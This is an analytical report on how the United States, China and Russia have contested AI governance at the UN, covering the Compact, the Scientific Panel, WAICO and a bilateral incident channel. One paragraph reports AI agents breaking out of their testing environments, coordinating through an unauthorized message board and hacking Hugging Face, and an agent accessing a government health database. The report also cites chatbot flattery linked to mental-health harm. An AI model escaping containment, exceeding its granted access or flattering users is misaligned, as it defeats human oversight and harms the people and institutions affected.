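Critics fear that China is using the UN to weaken human rights. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch told Lynch that governments must not use security "as a pretext for violations of human rights online or offline". Basu argues that China sees AI governance as a way to entrench state control, and warns that a Chinese language model, wherever people use it, might censor material on subjects such as the right to protest.

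China's mission did not answer Lynch's request for comment, but China laid out its position in its amendments. It argues that poverty deprives people of more than any online restriction does, so development comes first, and that states that block access to technology are themselves violating rights. It also argues that Western governments raise human rights selectively as a pretext for interfering in other countries.

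The point about development is serious, and many poorer governments agree with it. But it does not answer Bacciarelli's objection, because a country can build data centers and train engineers without a broad power to suppress information that it considers dangerous. China also accepted human rights language in its own resolution in July 2024, when the support of Western states depended on it, but left the term out of the Action Plan a year later.

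### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) alongside the Action Plan. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organization, headquartered in Shanghai, created to promote cooperation and "global governance" on AI.

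The first signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026). No Western country joined at the launch. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Kazakhstan signed three weeks after joining Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, so at least one government was willing to join both.

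WAICO is not yet operating. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, and China was the first country to ratify it, according to the Xinhua report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026). The report gives the number of founding members as 38. The foreign ministry said the organization would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the global South.

The foreign ministry has been vague about how WAICO fits with the UN. On 17 July a reporter asked its spokesman, Lin Jian, how WAICO relates to the UN's AI bodies. He replied that China has always favored AI governance within the UN framework and supports the Compact (Dong, 2026, *外交部：将推动世界人工智能合作组织尽早启动运转*), but he described no division of labor. Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi Jinping launched in 2023, but this friendly gesture did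 not bring the organization into the UN system.

Basu expected WAICO to complement the UN track, with China using it to build agreement among members and then coordinate their positions in New York. Tanner and colleagues think China wants to build an alternative structure. Some participants in a discussion they hosted in July, however, dismissed the launch as an "optics exercise" without clear commitments. Some also thought that China had done more for capacity-building by releasing open-source models than through diplomacy.

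If WAICO mainly trains officials and helps countries build infrastructure, it will support the UN's underfunded work. Competition is more likely over rules and standards. Lin said China wants countries to align their rules and standards as well as their development strategies, and the Dialogue is similarly meant to make national approaches work together.

WAICO's voting rules would make such agreements easier to reach than at the UN. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, its Council decides by consensus where possible and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. If all 38 founders ratify, 26 can hold a meeting and as few as 18 can pass a decision. The United States and the European Union, which forced China to rewrite its resolution in 2024, would have no vote unless they joined.

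## Where the two countries agreed and where they clashed

The United States and China have agreed on UN texts about AI more often than their speeches suggest. Between March 2024 and August 2025 they let four pass without a vote: the American resolution, the Chinese one, the Compact, and the resolution that founded the Panel and the Dialogue. In the autumn of 2026 they also agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. They disagree about how central the UN should be, whether scientific assessment leads to regulation, who picks the experts, and how to weigh human rights against access to technology. On most of these points, neither government got everything it wanted.

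### Texts that both accepted

Each country co-sponsored the other's 2024 resolution. Morning Star, a British newspaper, counts China among the 123 co-sponsors of the American text, and the White House cited the mutual co-sponsorship when Biden and Xi met in Lima that November. A state has to sign up as a co-sponsor, so co-sponsoring shows more support than staying silent while a text passes. But it committed both governments to little, since neither resolution was binding.

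The consensus on the Compact survived a late challenge from Russia. When the Assembly met in September 2024 to adopt the Pact for the Future, which included the Compact as an annex, Russia proposed an amendment under which the UN would not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved to take no action on the amendment. The Assembly agreed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, and the United States voted with the majority. Only Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria voted with Russia.

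China did not, although it had asked that spring for the Compact to include similar language on non-interference. The vote was procedural, so China did not have to reject the principle. It was probably unwilling to reopen a package that African and other developing countries wanted adopted.

Both governments also accepted that the Panel and the Dialogue would cover only non-military uses of AI. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a commentary by a digital rights group, warned during the negotiations that this could exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses. The two uses have been hard to separate, since even a civilian chatbot could make dangerous expertise easier to obtain. France argued at the Security Council in September 2026 that advanced models do this for cyber, biological and chemical expertise, the Center on International Cooperation reports.

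The United States does not want the UN to take up military AI elsewhere either. In 2025 it voted against a resolution on the subject after supporting a similar one in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it. The American delegation saw a risk of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", the same objection the United States makes to civilian AI governance.

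### The US-China channel for AI incidents

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The system would cover incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing did not say at first whether it would accept.

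Such incidents had already happened. That month the Panel published a brief on a swarm of OpenAI's autonomous agents that had broken out of their testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

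After a three-day summit between Trump and Xi in Washington, both governments announced on 26 September that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, said the one-page Chinese statement contained few details. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

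At a gala in New York on 10 November, Bessent still spoke of the channel as a plan. He said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). These are safety questions, and the second resembles the loss-of-control problem that Bengio raised with the Security Council a year earlier, when Kratsios dismissed "so-called existential risk".

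The arrangement fits the American position well because two sovereign governments deal with a shared danger directly, without creating an institution or giving other countries a say. It fits China's position less well, because China says that AI must not become a game for rich countries, and the channel leaves out most of the world. Still, China has never claimed that the UN should be the only channel, and a warning between the two leading developers may have to arrive faster than a meeting of 193 states allows.

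### How central the UN became

The Compact's draft of 1 April 2024 proposed a scientific panel and a fund. Negotiators kept the panel but dropped the fund. In the final text, states recognized that the UN has "an important role" in shaping, enabling and supporting AI governance, but did not call that role central.

The United States lost on the Panel, which it had called premature in its confidential paper that spring, but won on the fund. The language on the UN's role was also closer to the American position than to the Chinese one, as was the language in China's own resolution that summer. Neither country was solely responsible for these results, since Japan also doubted the need for new institutions and many developing countries wanted the Panel.

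Since then, governments have talked about AI at the UN far more than before. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. This attention does not in itself give the UN authority over AI. The center describes AI governance as moving at three levels: coalitions of like-minded states, the "narrow" US-China deal, and UN processes where these efforts might eventually meet.

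The UN is the main place where all states discuss AI, but it is not yet their main forum for making decisions about it. Its existing bodies do not have the "centralized control" that Washington warns about, and it is not yet the "main channel" that China wants it to be. Both countries have made their more practical commitments elsewhere, in Pax Silica, WAICO and the incident channel.

### The Panel's first report and the fear of drift

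The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue opened in Geneva. The central warning of the *Preliminary Report* is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The experts assessed seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights, child safety and the management of AI systems.

They found that the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind, as Tanner and colleagues report. They also documented links between severe harm to mental health and chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. They said governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well but may get clear evidence only when it is too late to act.

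The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicize the Panel's work. This is strong evidence that the Panel does not regulate. If a government reads that control methods are lagging, it can pass a law, start a research program or do nothing.

The United States replies that discussion can gradually turn into governance without any formal grant of power. Events around the report give that worry some support. Opening the Geneva session, Guterres called for a global governance system for AI, proposed a child safety pledge, and urged companies to run all AI data centers on renewable energy by 2030. Bengio and Ressa went further in their statements than a neutral summary would. Ressa said that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*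 (2026). The Panel plans a brief on how well governance instruments work, and if it finds that some work better than others, governments will feel pressure to adopt the better ones.

Readers can also draw a policy conclusion from the dilemma about late evidence, without any recommendation from the Panel. If clear proof may come too late, waiting for it is itself a risky policy.

However, this kind of pressure differs from control. Guterres cannot make his proposals binding, and a government that rejects the Panel's conclusions can say so and carry on as before. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues hosted also noted that the Dialogue is mandated to meet only once more. The main test of the American argument will be the talks on "common understandings" in New York in May 2027, when governments will negotiate language together for the first time in this process. If they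 turn scientific findings into expectations about national policy, Washington will have a stronger case. For now, Washington is worried about something that could happen, and it can resist that outcome by taking part in the talks.

China has a different reason to watch the Panel's work, because it wants capacity-building to be a core issue and some participants in the July discussion thought the report had taken the UN's account of AI beyond that subject and into safety and security. But the experts supported part of China's argument. They concluded that the AI divide comes from unequal capacity to influence how the technology develops, and that access alone would not close it. Countries also need infrastructure, trained people and public bodies able to govern AI.

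### The 2025 fight over the Panel and civil society

Governments spent the first half of 2025 negotiating how to choose the Panel's members and how much to involve people outside government. The negotiators took suggestions from civil society and others in February, then circulated a first draft and two revisions, which Global Partners Digital tracked.

| Text | Choosing the Panel | Role of companies, researchers and civil society in the Dialogue |
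|---|---|---|
| First revision | An independent appointment committee helps to oversee selection | Full participation alongside governments |
| Second revision, by June | Governments have more control over appointments | A single segment of the plenary |
| Adopted resolution, August | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call; the Assembly appoints them | A plenary open to all participants, with a separate high-level segment for governments |

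The Group of 77 and China said they could not support the draft as it stood in June. They wanted arrangements that would help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws, and they held that member states should come first in AI governance. Global Partners Digital thought this left little room for anyone else.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute over government influence on the Panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). The bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could give the Panel administrative guidance, and more influence over nominations. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Although Oweke represented one side, he treats the dispute as a real dilemma, because scientists need freedom from governments to be credible,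 but governments tend to ignore science that takes no account of their circumstances.

Each side got part of what it wanted. States can nominate candidates but do not approve the findings, so they have much more influence over who writes the reports than over what the reports contain.

The United States objected in February 2026 that authoritarian governments might influence the Panel. The objection is weakened by the fact that each expert is one of 40 and serves in a personal capacity, but a government that helps to place an expert may still hope for sympathetic advice. The American complaint about a "non-transparent" selection is stronger. An independent appointment committee might have addressed it, but governments had dropped that idea from the text eight months before the vote.

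They also left the Panel's working methods open. Oweke says they could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution out of "political expediency". At the climate and biodiversity panels, by contrast, a plenary of governments sets the rules for handling conflicts of interest and for reviewing and approving reports. Those panels take years to complete an assessment, whereas the AI Panel must report every year and can publish briefs between reports with less scientific scrutiny. This speed suits a technology that changes within months, but it gives outside experts less time to catch errors.

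Most governments agreed that influence from large technology companies was a danger. Oweke doubts that the Panel can avoid it, since four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American firms. China's bloc and the richer countries also wanted to limit the UN's own influence on the experts. Oweke writes that UN agencies compete for mandates and money and sometimes give governments self-serving advice. Governments therefore drew the Panel's administrative support from several agencies instead of relying on the Secretary-General's technology office alone.

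On the Dialogue, the United States ended up close to critics of state control, though it now shares few other aims with them. The digital rights group Global Partners Digital urged governments to avoid outcomes that only states had negotiated. The Trump administration also considers negotiated understandings unnecessary, even harmful. But Global Partners Digital wanted wider participation and stronger accountability, while the administration wants to keep the UN from shaping national policy.

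### Human rights and access to technology

China failed to remove the human rights advisory service from the Compact. In the final text, states acknowledged that the UN human rights office was advising governments and companies on human rights in the digital space, on request and within existing and voluntary resources. The United States had been open to the service, so this was a modest success for its side.

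The link between AI governance and human rights remained weak in 2025. Global Partners Digital welcomed stronger rights language in parts of the draft resolution but found no clear connection to the UN bodies that examine states' human rights records. Without that connection, a government can endorse rights in a text on AI and face no questions about how it uses the technology. Critics of Chinese censorship have reason to want it, as do critics of American companies, whose products people use in countries that have no power to regulate them.

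China had no more success with its demand for an end to "abusing unilateral coercive measures". Even its own resolution of July 2024 kept only an ambiguous phrase about international law. No UN agreement has made the United States lift its chip controls, and the bilateral talks of September 2026 did not address them either. China has won recognition that the AI divide matters, but not the concession it says would do most to close it.

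Development and human rights compete at the UN partly because the United States and China each emphasize the obligation that is harder for the other to meet. The two goals can be pursued together, since one program could give a poorer country computing power, trained engineers and protection against censorship.

### The Russian draft of November 2026

In November 2026 Russia asked the Assembly's Second Committee, where all member states discuss economic and development questions, to approve a draft resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions by the UN's count, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian reports give 42 abstentions. The UN dated its press release 25 November, but Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) appeared while it was still 24 November in New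 York.

Russia presented the draft as support for the two bodies after their first year. The draft would have states affirm the UN's central coordinating role in the global discussion of AI and back technology transfer, "digital sovereignty" and cultural and linguistic diversity, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. Kommersant reports that the draft also excludes military uses and requires respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The American resolution of 2024 contains the same human rights requirement, so a lack of human rights language cannot explain the opposition.

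Much of the opposition came from governments that support the Panel. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks had taken place. That process is probably the 2027 review of the Compact. A majority could use the resolution to fix its priorities now and cite them as agreed language when the review begins. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United Kingdom said the vote showed a lack of consensus.

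Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, replied that his delegation had removed the most problematic passages after complaints about parallel negotiations, selective quotation from the Dialogue's summary and too much attention to open-source technology. He said some states did not want the document to set out priorities for helping developing countries or to express concern about the concentration of technology in a few companies and countries. That may be true of some states, but it does not address the EU's point about timing.

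The United States objected that the draft favored particular technologies and approaches. It was almost certainly among the 57 countries that voted against the draft. EconoTimes also lists Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay as voting against. In February, only Paraguay had joined the United States in opposing the Panel's members. The wider opposition does not mean that Europe has adopted the American position, because the EU wanted to protect the process that states had agreed on, and Washington rejects much of it.

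None of these reports says how China voted. China had good reasons to vote in favor, since the draft matched many of its positions on the UN's central role, technology transfer and digital sovereignty. But it was not among the co-sponsors, which Kommersant lists as Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea.

Votes were common at that session, where the committee voted on 12 of its 13 texts, but the level of opposition was unusual. A text on trade and development drew only three votes against. Support was also low compared with earlier AI resolutions, since China had gathered more than 140 sponsors for its own in 2024. At least 55 of the Group of 77's 134 members did not vote in favor.

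Two developing countries expressed reservations about the draft. Mexico voted for it but asked others to respect the Assembly's mandates for the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia, which co-leads the group on AI capacity-building with China, abstained, saying that nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. The draft still needs approval from the full Assembly, which was due to consider it in December 2026.
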